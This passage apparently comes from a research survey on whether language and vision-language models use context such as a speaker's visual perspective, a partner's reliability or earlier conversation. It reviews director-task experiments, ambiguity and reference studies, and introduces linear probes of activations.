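A low score on this task doesn't show whether a model lacked information about what the user can see or had it but didn't use it. If o3 picks a star in a blocked cell when the user asks for the smallest star, it may have failed to detect the cell's grey back, or it may have detected it and still compared every star in the grid. Asking the model which stars the user can see would help distinguish these cases, but the task didn't include that question.

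The text tables partly fill this gap, because a model doesn't need to recognize a grey back if the cell contains the word "BLOCKED". Accuracy on text tables across the four models, excluding the left-right trials, still fell from 95% to 42% when there was an occluded competitor. On pictures, it fell from 74% to 29%. Difficulty recognizing what is in the pictures therefore explains why the picture scores were lower overall, but not most of the drop. The models still had to connect "BLOCKED" with what the user could be asking for, and the scores don't show whether they missed the connection or made it and ignored it.

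Prunty and colleagues did ask about visibility in a separate task, where a number or letter lay on the floor in front of or behind a figure standing in a room. o3 correctly judged whether the figure could see the symbol in 75% to 79% of trials, depending on the direction the figure faced. This is weak evidence of whether o3 knew which stars were visible through a grid, because judging whether something is behind a person's back is a different problem from judging whether a panel hides it.

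The request given to these models was less open to interpretation than those in later studies. In the trials behind the table, the user said "from my point of view". Prunty and colleagues print two versions of the background text. One says the user wants an item they can see, and the other says the user has never seen the grid before and doesn't know where the items are. Including an occluded star in the comparison conflicts with both versions. But OpenAI released all four models in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well respond differently to the same text.

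### Nine models and a partition

Zhang and colleagues included the missing question. They tested nine models from six companies on 12 rendered scenes like the block scene, in which a partition hid one block from the director. From the model's side, the hidden block was always the largest or the smallest, whichever the director asked for.

Each model received three separate prompts for every scene. One asked only which blocks the director could see, one asked only which block to move, and the third asked both questions in that order. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times and counted the majority result. The entries are numbers of scenes out of 12.

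| Model | Visible blocks, asked alone | Move, asked alone | Egocentric choice, asked alone | Visible blocks, asked first | Move, after that question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
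| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

The average of 12.0% correct moves comes almost entirely from one model. Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in every scene, while the other eight models together were right in one scene out of 96. Those eight did much worse than the adults in the experiments with candles and erasers, who moved the wrong object in a minority of trials.

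Zhang and colleagues also ran two control tests on seven of the models. In one, they removed the partition. In the other, they kept it but moved the director to the model's side of the table. Both changes let the director see all of the blocks, so the right answer was the block that, from the model's own view, fit the instruction. Every model chose that block in at least 11 of 12 scenes in each control, counting answers that named the right block but called its blue color "cyan". The models could evidently see the blocks, compare their sizes and answer in the required form.

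The controls can't show whether the six models that failed the main test inferred the director's view but didn't use it, or never inferred it. In either case, a model that always picks the largest block when the instruction includes "largest" would get full marks in both controls and none in the main scenes.

They are much more informative about Gemini 3.0 Pro. It could have passed the main test with a shortcut, such as taking the second-largest block whenever the picture contains a partition. That shortcut would have failed when the director sat on the model's side, because the partition was still in the picture. Gemini got all 12 of those scenes right, and all 12 of a further set with four blocks. Its choice changed with what the director could see, as expected of a model that uses this information.

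For the other models, the 71.3% and 12.0% figures come from separate prompts, so comparing them does not reliably measure information that the models had and did not use. The information in one run may have been missing from the other. GPT-5.4 could list the blocks that the director saw in ten scenes when that was the whole task, but it may never have worked out the list when it only had to choose a block. Some models were also not very good at listing the blocks. Kimi K2.6 got the list right in only five scenes, so it probably lacked the information in many of the scenes where it made an egocentric choice.

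Asking about visibility before asking for a move raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. For five models, the number of correct moves equaled the number of correct lists of visible blocks, as would be expected if the move followed from the list, but the totals don't show whether both were correct in the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly improved, with eight correct lists and two correct moves. GPT-5.4 did not improve, and it got worse at listing the visible blocks.

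Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement by saying that reasoning "rescues several models", based on figures from the prompt with two questions. That prompt makes a model write down an intermediate result, but it also specifies which result to work out. The experiment had no condition in which models reasoned freely before the move without being asked about visibility, so it can't show how much reasoning alone would have helped.

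In the scenes with four blocks, the six models that had failed still did badly when asked only for the move. Grok 4.3 got three scenes right and the other five models got none. For at least one model, the benefit of first asking what someone sees shrank with four blocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right move in ten of 12 scenes with three blocks and in five of 12 with four.

### Taking the report question out

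Two months later, Guo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, challenged the usual interpretation of such results. Many tests ask for the report and the action in one prompt, and count a correct report followed by a wrong action as a failure to use the information. This interpretation is valid only if asking for the report doesn't change the action. They tested whether it does with pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included the question "Which numbered blocks can the director see?" and a field for the answer.

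The test used 160 scenes and collected five replies to each prompt in each scene, or 800 replies per prompt and model. The partition always hid the largest block from the director. In one scene, the director sees blocks 1 and 8, and the partition hides block 2, the largest of the three. Block 1 is larger than block 8, so when the director says "move the largest block", the right answer is block 1. These are the percentages of replies in which the model chose the hidden block.

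| Model | Without the visibility question | With the visibility question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 |

The question raised the rate of egocentric choices by 12 to 88 percentage points on the six GPT models and by 17 on Qwen3.8-27B. Guo and colleagues detected no change on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. They gave GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, only the version with the question. It chose the occluded block in two of 800 replies, so the question can have added few, if any, egocentric choices.

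GPT-5.6 Terra's results show that testing only one version of a prompt can be misleading. With the visibility question, the model chose the occluded block in 92% of its replies, and most of those replies also listed the visible blocks correctly. Without the question, it chose the right block in 91% of replies. Anyone who saw only the first set of results would conclude that the model knows what the director sees but doesn't use it.

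Any additional question might have distracted the models, so in some runs Guo and colleagues replaced the question about the director's view with "How many blocks are on the table?" This changed egocentric choices by at most 5.4 points on the five GPT models that received it and reduced them by 15.3 points on Qwen3.8-27B. So it matters that the question is about the director's view.

Telling the models which blocks the director could see, instead of asking them, did not have the same effect either. On all four models that received both versions, egocentric choices were 28 to 87 points more common with the question than with the statement. The statement alone increased egocentric choices only on GPT-6 Sol, by 20.8 points, and reduced them on Qwen.

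Three GPT models also received the visibility question after the request, so they chose a block before reporting what was visible. They still chose the occluded block 19 to 63 points more often than without the question. They could read both the request and the question before answering, so reading the question was apparently enough, without writing the report first.

### What the director means and what the model will move

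Models listed the visible blocks about equally well whether the prompt ended with "Which number will you move?" or "Which number does the director mean?" This is evidence against the possibility that models make more egocentric choices because the visibility question makes them worse at working out the director's view.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, adding the visibility question increased egocentric choices by 49 to 88 points when the models had to say what they would move, but by at most 3.6 points when they had to say what the director meant. So these models could work out which blocks the director saw and use that to interpret "the largest block", but they didn't do so when asked about their own move.

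Guo and colleagues propose that the visibility question leads a model to take "the largest block", in a request about its own move, to mean the largest in its own view. They compare this with a survey that asked people about their relationship and about their life as a whole. When the two questions came as a pair, people answered the second as if it excluded the relationship, since they had just covered that. Similarly, a model that is asked separately about the director's view might take the question about its own move to be about something other than that view.

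Two small changes to the request support this. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced egocentric choices by 12 to 76 points on the six GPT models. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" increased them by 4 to 31 points on four of the six. Both questions ask for the same action, but the first draws attention to the director's wishes and the second to the model's own part.

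The comparison with surveys is a less convincing explanation of why the reading changes. It fits the finding that stating which blocks are visible has less effect than asking about them, because a statement doesn't set up a contrast between two questions. But the survey effect depends on having just given an answer, and the models made more egocentric choices even when the visibility question came second. The comparison is also only an analogy, since Guo and colleagues did not test whether people in the director task react to the question this way.

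Even if the proposed reading is right, it doesn't fully justify the model's choice. If someone says "move the largest block" and the listener can tell which block she means, moving a different one is usually a mistake. The choice is defensible only if the director might want whichever block is largest, even if she can't see it. Guo and colleagues' basic prompt allows this possibility because it specifies when the director can see a block but not whether she knows about the blocks she can't see.

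Egocentric choices became less frequent on all six GPT models when the prompt asked which blocks the director *knows* are on the table instead of which ones she can see. On GPT-5.6 Terra, they fell from 92% to 6%. Even in replies that said the director did not know about the occluded block, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose it 36% to 47% of the time. A belief that the director knew about the block can't explain those choices, though it might explain the egocentric choices of the other three models.

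### Two models that wrote out their reasoning

The GPT models do not show their reasoning, but Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B do. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify 4,800 of these reasoning traces by the rule that led to the chosen block. Two people who did not know the hypothesis also classified 36 of the traces. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36, and the other on 34.

When the prompt included the visibility question and asked Qwen what it would move, Qwen took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of its traces. Without the visibility question, it did so in 12%. When the prompt asked what the director meant, Qwen did so in one trace out of 800. In one of the traces with this reading, it wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks".

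The traces also show that Qwen chose the same wrong block for different reasons depending on whether it was asked the visibility question. With the question, it made 334 egocentric choices, and in 318 of them it had correctly concluded that the director could not see the block but chose it anyway. Without the question, it made 199. In 114 of those, it had wrongly concluded that the director could see the block, and in another 83, it had reached no conclusion.

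Muse Glimmer-30B had a different problem. When asked what the director could see, it made 163 egocentric choices, and in 160 of them it had listed the chosen block as visible to the director. Its list of visible blocks was right in about 65% of replies, compared with about 95% for Qwen. Mistakes about the director's view are the natural explanation for Muse's egocentric choices, and there is no need to suppose that it read the request differently.

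Guo and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. A model may choose a block first and then write a reason for it. But when the wording changed, Qwen's traces changed along with its choices, in the way the proposed reading predicts.

### Telling the model what the director knows

If the models misread the request, a clearer request should help. Guo and colleagues added one sentence explaining that the director doesn't know about the blocks she can't see, so her words refer only to blocks she can see. Fewer than 1% of replies from each model given this sentence combined a correct report with an egocentric choice. For the six GPT models, that share had been between 11% and 83% without the sentence.

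With the sentence in place, including the visibility question in the prompt also had little effect. In the three GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested for this, adding the question raised egocentric choices by 38 to 81 points without the sentence, but changed them by only −0.9 to +3.0 points with it.

Each half of the sentence helped on its own, but less reliably than the full sentence. When the text stated only what the director knew, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a correct report but made an egocentric choice in 16.3% of replies. When the text stated only what the director's words referred to, GPT-6 Luna did so in 10.9%. For GPT-6 Luna, the improvement may have come partly from the extra text itself, since adding an irrelevant sentence saying that a computer program drew the picture lowered the share of such replies by 13.3 points.

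With the full sentence, the six GPT models chose the right block in 53% to 96% of replies. In most of their remaining mistakes, they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 44% of its replies, apparently because it took "largest" to refer to the number. These mistakes don't come from ignoring the director's view, but a test that scored moves only as right or wrong would have counted them together with egocentric choices. Muse Glimmer-30B still chose the occluded block in 18% of replies, and each of those replies listed the block as visible. This is what one would expect if it had misjudged the director's view, which a sentence about the director's words can't correct.

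This improvement could mean that models had interpreted the request differently before, but the sentence could also have prompted them to use information they had but weren't using. The contrast between "Which number does the director mean?" and "Which number will you move?" is stronger evidence for a different interpretation, because neither question tells the model which blocks to compare.

The sentence does show that Qwen and the GPT models could apply the director's view to the request. None of them needed better information about the scene to stop making egocentric choices. The director's view may have had some influence on the original choices but been outweighed by something else. These experiments can't rule this out because they recorded only which block a model named, not how close it came to naming another.

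### Why asking helped in one design and hurt in the other

Asking about visibility made correct moves much more common in Zhang and colleagues' scenes and less common in most of Guo and colleagues' tests. For GPT-5.5, the one model in both studies, the results differed mainly when it did not have to list the visible blocks first. Without listing them, it made the right move in none of Zhang and colleagues' 12 scenes and in 93% of replies in Guo and colleagues' study. When it had to list them, it was right in ten of the 12 scenes (83%) and in 80% of replies, respectively.

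The two studies' results for GPT-5.5 are therefore roughly similar when the model is asked the visibility question, but differ when it isn't. The same pattern holds more generally. Without the question, most models in the first study made an egocentric choice almost every time, so adding it could hardly raise the rate. In the second study, five of the six GPT models almost never made an egocentric choice without the question, so there was little room for it to help.

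| | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 12 | 160 |
| Labels | Letters and colors | Digits on the blocks |
| Answers | Color words | Digits |
| Director's request | Largest or smallest block | Largest block |
| Reasoning | No chain of thought when asked only for the move | Medium reasoning effort |
| Egocentric choices without the visibility question | 78% over nine models | 2% to 37%, depending on the model |

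The digit labels are probably not the main cause. They give "the largest block" a second meaning, the block with the largest digit, and in 40 of the 160 scenes that was also the occluded block. But in the other 120 scenes, where reading "largest" as the largest digit would not lead to the occluded block, the visibility question still increased the GPT models' egocentric choices by 12 to 87 points.

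The wording could matter more. Guo and colleagues' prompt explains the rule for what the director can see even when it includes no question about her view, which may be enough to make a model consider it. The prompt also mentions that the model can see every block in the picture. Guo and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to answer from its own view once it has dealt with the director's view in the visibility question.

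The reasoning settings are another plausible explanation. A model that answers immediately may not work out the director's view unless asked, so the question gives it information it would otherwise lack. A model that reasons first may work out the director's view anyway. Without the visibility question, Qwen did so in 751 of its 800 traces and Muse in all 800. For such a model, the question adds little information and mainly affects how the model reads the request. This would also fit SimpleToM's results, where the reminder helped three models that do not reason before answering by default.

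But nobody has tested this explanation, and it leaves several results unexplained. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every scene right without being asked about visibility, while GPT-5.4 got none right even when asked. Qwen's results are the hardest to explain. Compared with no question, Qwen made more egocentric choices when the visibility question came in the same message as the request, whether before or after it, and fewer when the question came in a separate message before the request. The scenes, labels and reasoning effort were the same each time, so they can't by themselves determine whether asking helps or hurts.

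Guo and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which difference between the two designs is responsible. Researchers could resolve much of this by testing the same models on both sets of scenes with both wordings, with and without reasoning, and with and without the visibility question. For now, the 12.0% in the first study has more than one possible explanation. The visibility question can't have caused it, because that prompt didn't include the question. But the models may not have worked out the director's view before answering, or they may have taken the request to be about their own view. Nobody has tried adding the clarifying sentence to those 12 scenes.

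## Ambiguous instructions in conversation and shared tasks

In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues published AmbiBench, a set of sentence-sorting tasks in which a model had to combine a vague instruction with a few labeled examples, because either alone could leave unclear which feature of a sentence decided its label. In later tests, the context comes from a conversation or a shared task, such as what a partner has said before or how reliable that partner has been. Some also let the model request clarification from the speaker, unlike the tests with partitions and grids.

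### A speaker whose omissions mislead

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models learn from experience how to interpret a particular speaker. The model follows the speaker's instructions and places colored blocks on a grid by writing their coordinates. In one instruction, the speaker asks for three blue blocks in front of some existing blue ones, and then for "two blocks" to the left of the new tower, without giving a color for the last two. The natural guess is blue, because people tend to assume that an unstated color stays the same.

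Philosophers of language call this kind of guess cancelable. The speaker could add "red ones, I mean" without contradicting herself, but she couldn't change the number from two without doing so. In this experiment, feedback cancels wrong guesses by showing the model the intended structure after each attempt.

Two speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a color or a number. The natural guess about the missing detail is always right for Pragmatic Pia but wrong in eight of the 12 cases for Literal Lisa. A good listener should therefore keep trusting what Lisa says but stop relying on guesses about what she leaves out.

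In the first experiment, the models rated from 1 to 4 how certain they were of each structure. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction and gave no ratings. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. Another model answered every question correctly. The table shows the models' average confidence on incomplete instructions, calculated from Bila and colleagues' regression, and the average number of questions they asked each speaker.

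| Model | Confidence with Lisa | Confidence with Pia | Questions to Lisa | Questions to Pia | Correct structures, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 0 | 0.25 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.62 | 2.92 | 12 | 11.75 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 was clearly less confident with Lisa, Gemini somewhat less and Claude barely less. When the instructions were complete and the models had nothing to fill in, their confidence was the same for both speakers, so they hadn't just concluded that Lisa was careless.

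Under the scoring rule, following the natural guess earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, where p is the probability that the guess is right. Asking earns 5 points if the model then builds correctly, so it is the better choice when p is below 0.75. The value of p is 1 for Pia and 1/3 for Lisa. A model given these values at the start would do best to ask Lisa 12 questions and Pia none, earning 180 points on the incomplete instructions. Always asking would earn 120, and always guessing would earn 80.

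None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, and Gemini asked about nearly every omission regardless of the speaker. Claude asked Lisa slightly more often, but the difference is too small to interpret. The averages and the total of 168 questions imply only four sessions per model, which would make the difference 38 questions against 34.

### Using a speaker's record for one output and not another

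Bila and colleagues call this a dissociation between judgment and action. GPT-5.1 uses information about Lisa's record when it lowers its ratings for her, but it may not use that information when deciding whether to ask a question. Whether a model uses context can therefore depend on which output is measured, and a sensible rating is weak evidence that the model will act sensibly.

However, the two experiments took place in separate sessions. Asking for a rating after every structure may have led the models to keep track of the speakers, much as asking about visibility changed models' choices in the director task. The results of the second experiment show only that Lisa's record was in the prompt.

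In the first experiment, the speaker's record affected what GPT-5.1 and Gemini built, but not how often they asked questions. GPT-5.1 followed the natural guess on 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions and 79% of Lisa's, and Gemini did so on 89% and 70%. Both models tried another color or height more often with Lisa. Claude followed the natural guess on 92% of incomplete instructions from each speaker.

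One possible reason is that the models misidentified how the speakers differed. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the two, all three models described Pia as easier to follow but Lisa as leaving out more information, although both left out the same amount. A model that makes this mistake has no reason to treat an omission by Pia differently from the same omission by Lisa. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a model's later answers may not reflect how it made its decisions.

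People in an earlier version of the experiment could also type questions. Half of the participants never did. The other 40 asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. They adapted to the speaker more than the models did, but the comparison is rough because they lost no points for asking and got no answers.

The second experiment also suggests that models can make mistakes even after they get the missing information. A model that always followed the natural guess and made no other mistakes would get 80% of all structures right. Gemini and Claude did better than that by asking questions, but both still made errors. Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got 14% of its structures wrong, or almost six out of 40. When instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95% of structures correctly. If that rate held in this experiment, most of Gemini's errors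 came after it had been told the missing color or number.

### Answering, hedging or asking

The models in Ellinger and Groh's *It Depends* (2025) could also ask questions, but the basic prompt didn't mention this option. Each conversation has one sentence about each of several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum. The user then asks a question such as "Why can it fly?" Common knowledge rules out the drum but leaves two candidates. There are 227 conversations with two candidates and 52 easier ones with only one. They are built around eight questions of this kind and translated into four languages besides English.

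Ellinger and Groh counted a reply as correct if it asked what the user meant, hedged ("if you mean the owl ...") or explained both candidates. A reply that explained only the owl was wrong. With one candidate, all five models were correct at least 90% of the time in every language. The table below gives the English results with two candidates, in percent. The last column counts correct replies that mentioned both candidates and left out the drum.

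| Model | Correct | Correct when asked for simple language | Mentioned exactly the two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | 11.9 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The middle column is the most useful here because adding "Respond in simple language" gives the model no information about what "it" refers to and doesn't remove any knowledge about owls. Yet GPT-4o went from mostly correct replies to mostly wrong ones. Across the five languages, its share of hedged replies fell from 35% to 2%, and its share of clarifying questions fell from 5% to almost zero. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors. GPT-4o may have failed to apply what it knew, or may have taken the request for simple language as a request for one short answer.

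Ellinger and Groh also told GPT-4o to reason about the ambiguity first and to ask for clarification if it remained. Correct replies fell from 81.1% to 44.5%. About half the time, the model chose one candidate and ignored the other, although it identified each one correctly when asked about it alone. Those separate answers show that GPT-4o can supply the relevant fact, but not that the model retrieved it during the conversation. Ellinger and Groh say they can't guarantee that the models represent or use this knowledge.

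The order of the list also mattered, although it is irrelevant to which items can fly. When Ellinger and Groh tried every order, 41% of GPT-4o's picks were third in the list and only 25% were second. A preference for certain positions may have outweighed common knowledge in some replies.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,400 pairs of better and worse replies, almost all of them about things that can fly. On the other seven questions, correct replies rose from 13% to 96%. Much of this gain came from asking and hedging, which require little knowledge of the candidates. But the share of all replies that mentioned exactly the two candidates also rose, from about 4% to 41%. Examples about flying could hardly have taught the model which things are sweet or made of wood, so it probably had much of this knowledge already and learned to apply it. After training, the model also began to ask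 and hedge unnecessarily when only one candidate fit.

Ellinger and Groh attribute the shortage of questions partly to training on human ratings of single replies, which tend to favor a full answer over a question. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from Shaikh and colleagues (2025), who analyzed logs of real conversations between people and assistants. The assistants took steps to establish shared understanding far less often than people did, and early failures to do so predicted later trouble. Because such logs record only behavior, they don't measure what the assistants had worked out about the user.

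Gemini and Claude asked questions much more often in the block-building experiment, where the prompt listed asking as an option that carried a penalty. In a pilot without the penalty, the models asked about almost every omission. How often a model asks therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the prompt invites questions. A model that answers without asking may still have represented the ambiguity, and researchers can try to decode this from its activations.

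### Choosing between "this one" and "that one"

The meaning of words such as "this" and "mine" depends on who is speaking and where that person is. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked seven vision-language models to choose these words for a speaker. A boy and a girl stand on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it, one of them marked with a green square. The model plays one of the children and chooses among four sentences about the marked object, such as "I prefer this one" and "You prefer that one". The prompt names the speaker and says which child is looking at the object to show a preference and which child the object is close to.

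In the version with "mine" and "yours", the prompt states who owns the object instead. A third version requires only the object's name. A separate group of 120 people did each version with pictures that showed the same information through speech bubbles and lines of gaze.

| Words to choose | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | 99.8% | Close to people |
| "Mine" or "yours" | 93.4% | 85.7% (Llama-4-Scout) |
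| "This one" or "that one" | 83.0% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

Four smaller models scored close to chance (25%) on "this one" and "that one". But when Dong and colleagues asked questions such as "Is the object close to you as the speaker?", the seven models were right 91% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o scored lowest on these questions and highest on choosing the words.

This result suggests, but does not clearly show, that a model had the context and did not use it. The prompt stated which child the object was close to, so a model could answer the control question by repeating part of the prompt, without having worked out the same thing when choosing a sentence. The high scores do show that the models could connect "close to the boy" with the role they were playing, at least when asked.

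Dong and colleagues also removed the statement about closeness from the prompt. For "this one" and "that one", only GPT-4o's accuracy clearly fell, so it must have been using the statement. The other models may not have used it, or may have got the same information from the picture. Removing the green square as well lowered accuracy further, but this also removed the mark showing which object to talk about.

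When Dong and colleagues told the three strongest models to consider step by step who was speaking, whose preference it was and who owned the object, the models came close to human accuracy on "mine" and "yours". But similar instructions about distance helped GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout only slightly with "this one" and "that one", and mainly by reducing their errors with "I" and "you".

Some of the remaining errors may come from the words themselves, since English has no fixed distance at which "this" becomes "that". People disagreed with the answer key in 17% of their choices. The task also tests choosing words rather than following instructions, and a model that chooses the wrong word might still understand that word when a speaker uses it.

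### Names that partners settle on

Zeng and colleagues studied how partners settle on names for things that have no obvious name, using pictures of baskets. A director described 12 baskets one at a time in a text chat, and a matcher had to pick them out of a set with four extra baskets and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. One pair of people ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent".

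The study compared 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of AI models and 39 mixed pairs. The AI partner was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and it received everything both partners had written. Pairs of people improved from about 80% correct to more than 90% while using fewer words. AI pairs fell from 92% to 77%, and they used about three times as many words as people in the first round and no fewer in later rounds. When the AI directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by around 15 points per round. When a person directed the AI, accuracy started lowest of all groups and didn't improve.

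Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground. The experiment does show that having the conversation in the prompt was not enough for good performance. But in later rounds, the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood every description would lose points. Some of the decline therefore reflects poor tracking of the list rather than a failure to use earlier descriptions.

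Some of their follow-up results also make the conclusion less certain. They tested additional AI pairs with reasoning switched on, but at most two per setting.

| Reasoning setting of GPT-5.2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

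Zeng and colleagues note that accuracy didn't rise steadily, but 91.7% is only one mistake in 12 baskets, so it had little room to rise. These rows don't show the main experiment's steep decline. With so few pairs, the absence of a decline could be due to chance, but it leaves open whether the decline in the main experiment came from an inability to use earlier conversation or from answering without reasoning.

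Word reuse also doesn't show whether the models used the earlier conversation. AI pairs repeated at least 60% of the wording of each description from one round to the next. They may have been drawing on the conversation, or the same model may describe the same picture in similar words each time. Testing a director that had to describe the baskets without seeing the earlier rounds could distinguish these explanations.

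Results from other experiments vary. According to Zeng and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that AI pairs became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds with abstract shapes, while mixed pairs did poorly. After each round, both partners learned whether the choice was right. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models could often follow increasingly short descriptions but were worse at producing them. The photos in their test were easy to tell apart, so a short description may have been clear even without the earlier ones.

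*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on transcripts of pairs of people matching pictures of baskets or dogs. The models had to put the same pictures in order. Three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got between 46% and 77% right in a single round, while the people had got everything right. None of the seven improved consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair. Here too, the earlier talk was available in the prompt, but we can't tell from the scores whether the models failed to connect old and new descriptions or had trouble matching any description to a picture.

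### One builder and three directors

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied a task in which no participant has the complete context. Three directors each know what one side of a toy-block structure should look like. A builder, who knows none of the sides, receives an instruction from each director on every turn and follows one. Language models play all four roles in text. Everyone knows what is already on the board, and the builder can ask for clarification instead of making a move.

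They measured, in percentage points, how much of the structure the group added in 20 turns. Some games began with part of the structure already in place. In the last row, the builder is GPT-4.1-mini in both columns, and only the directors differ.

| Who has which information | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder with all three views and no directors | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Directors and builder who all have all three views | 10.1 | 16.1 |
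| Directors who each have one view, builder who has none | 5.8 | 7.9 |

A single builder working alone completed more than 90% of each structure on average, but it had a tool that suggested legal moves based on the correct structure. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model can reliably build from the three views without such a tool.

In the second row, every model had the full context in its prompt, and the groups still made little progress. They made even less when the information was divided, although for GPT-4.1-mini the difference is within the margin of error. Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of the difficulty. Since the builder could only follow one of the directors' instructions, the scores don't show whether the directors gave poor instructions or the builder interpreted them poorly.

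VanderHoeven and colleagues found that the directors caused at least some of the trouble. Moves succeeded more often when a director correctly described the color, size and layer of a block in its own view. Some directors also kept giving instructions about their side of the structure after it was complete, and moves based on those instructions failed more often. These directors had both their own view and the state of the board in their prompts, so they could have worked out that nothing remained to be done. Neither result shows whether the directors compared their view with the board and ignored the outcome, or never compared them.

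They also define a fully usable instruction. Everything it says must be true of the director's view, at least one thing it says must not yet be true of the board, and the builder must be able to recover what the director meant. They express the last requirement as the number of facts in the instruction that are true of the director's view, divided by the number of facts that are either in the instruction or still missing from the board. Padding and ambiguity lower this ratio by increasing the denominator.

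This is a strict standard. If each block counts as one fact and two blocks are missing, a director who correctly asks for one of them gets a ratio of 1/2, even though the builder knows exactly what to do. The definition is more useful for predicting kinds of failure. False or irrelevant instructions should lead to moves that fail, while padded or ambiguous ones should lead to moves that are possible but wrong. The results fit the first prediction better than the second, since giving two instructions at once had almost no effect on the outcome.

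Telling the builder to consider what the directors meant, not just what they said, had little effect. It raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini played the directors, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and made no clear difference when GPT-5.4-mini did. A tool for trying out moves helped more consistently. With GPT-4.1-mini in all roles, progress was 5.8 points with the tool and 1.4 without it. VanderHoeven and colleagues see this as evidence that exploring several interpretations helps the builder reason about what the directors mean. But the tool also estimates how much each move would advance the structure, so the builder could pick the move with the highest estimate without working out what any director meant.

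## Reading context from a model's activations

When a model moves the wrong block, researchers can train a probe on its activations to check whether the model had computed what the speaker sees. A successful probe is evidence that it had, provided that the probe read this information from the activations and did not compute it from other information there.

### Training a probe on the block scene

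Suppose a researcher wants to know if a model's activations encode whether the speaker can see the large block. She makes 300 versions of the scene and labels each one 1 if the speaker can see that block and 0 if not. She gives each scene to the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. Researchers often choose the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. In gpt-oss-20b, each scene would yield a list of 2,880 numbers.

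A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(speaker sees the large block) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w · h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. The researcher fits the probe by choosing the w and b that best reproduce her labels, without changing the language model. A simpler probe averages the activations for each label and assigns a new scene to the label whose average is closer to the scene's activations.

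She then tests the probe on new scenes. Its accuracy on the training scenes means little, because a probe with 2,880 weights can usually fit 300 scenes perfectly even if the labels are random. The new scenes also need new layouts, because otherwise the probe may only be recognizing layouts from the training scenes.

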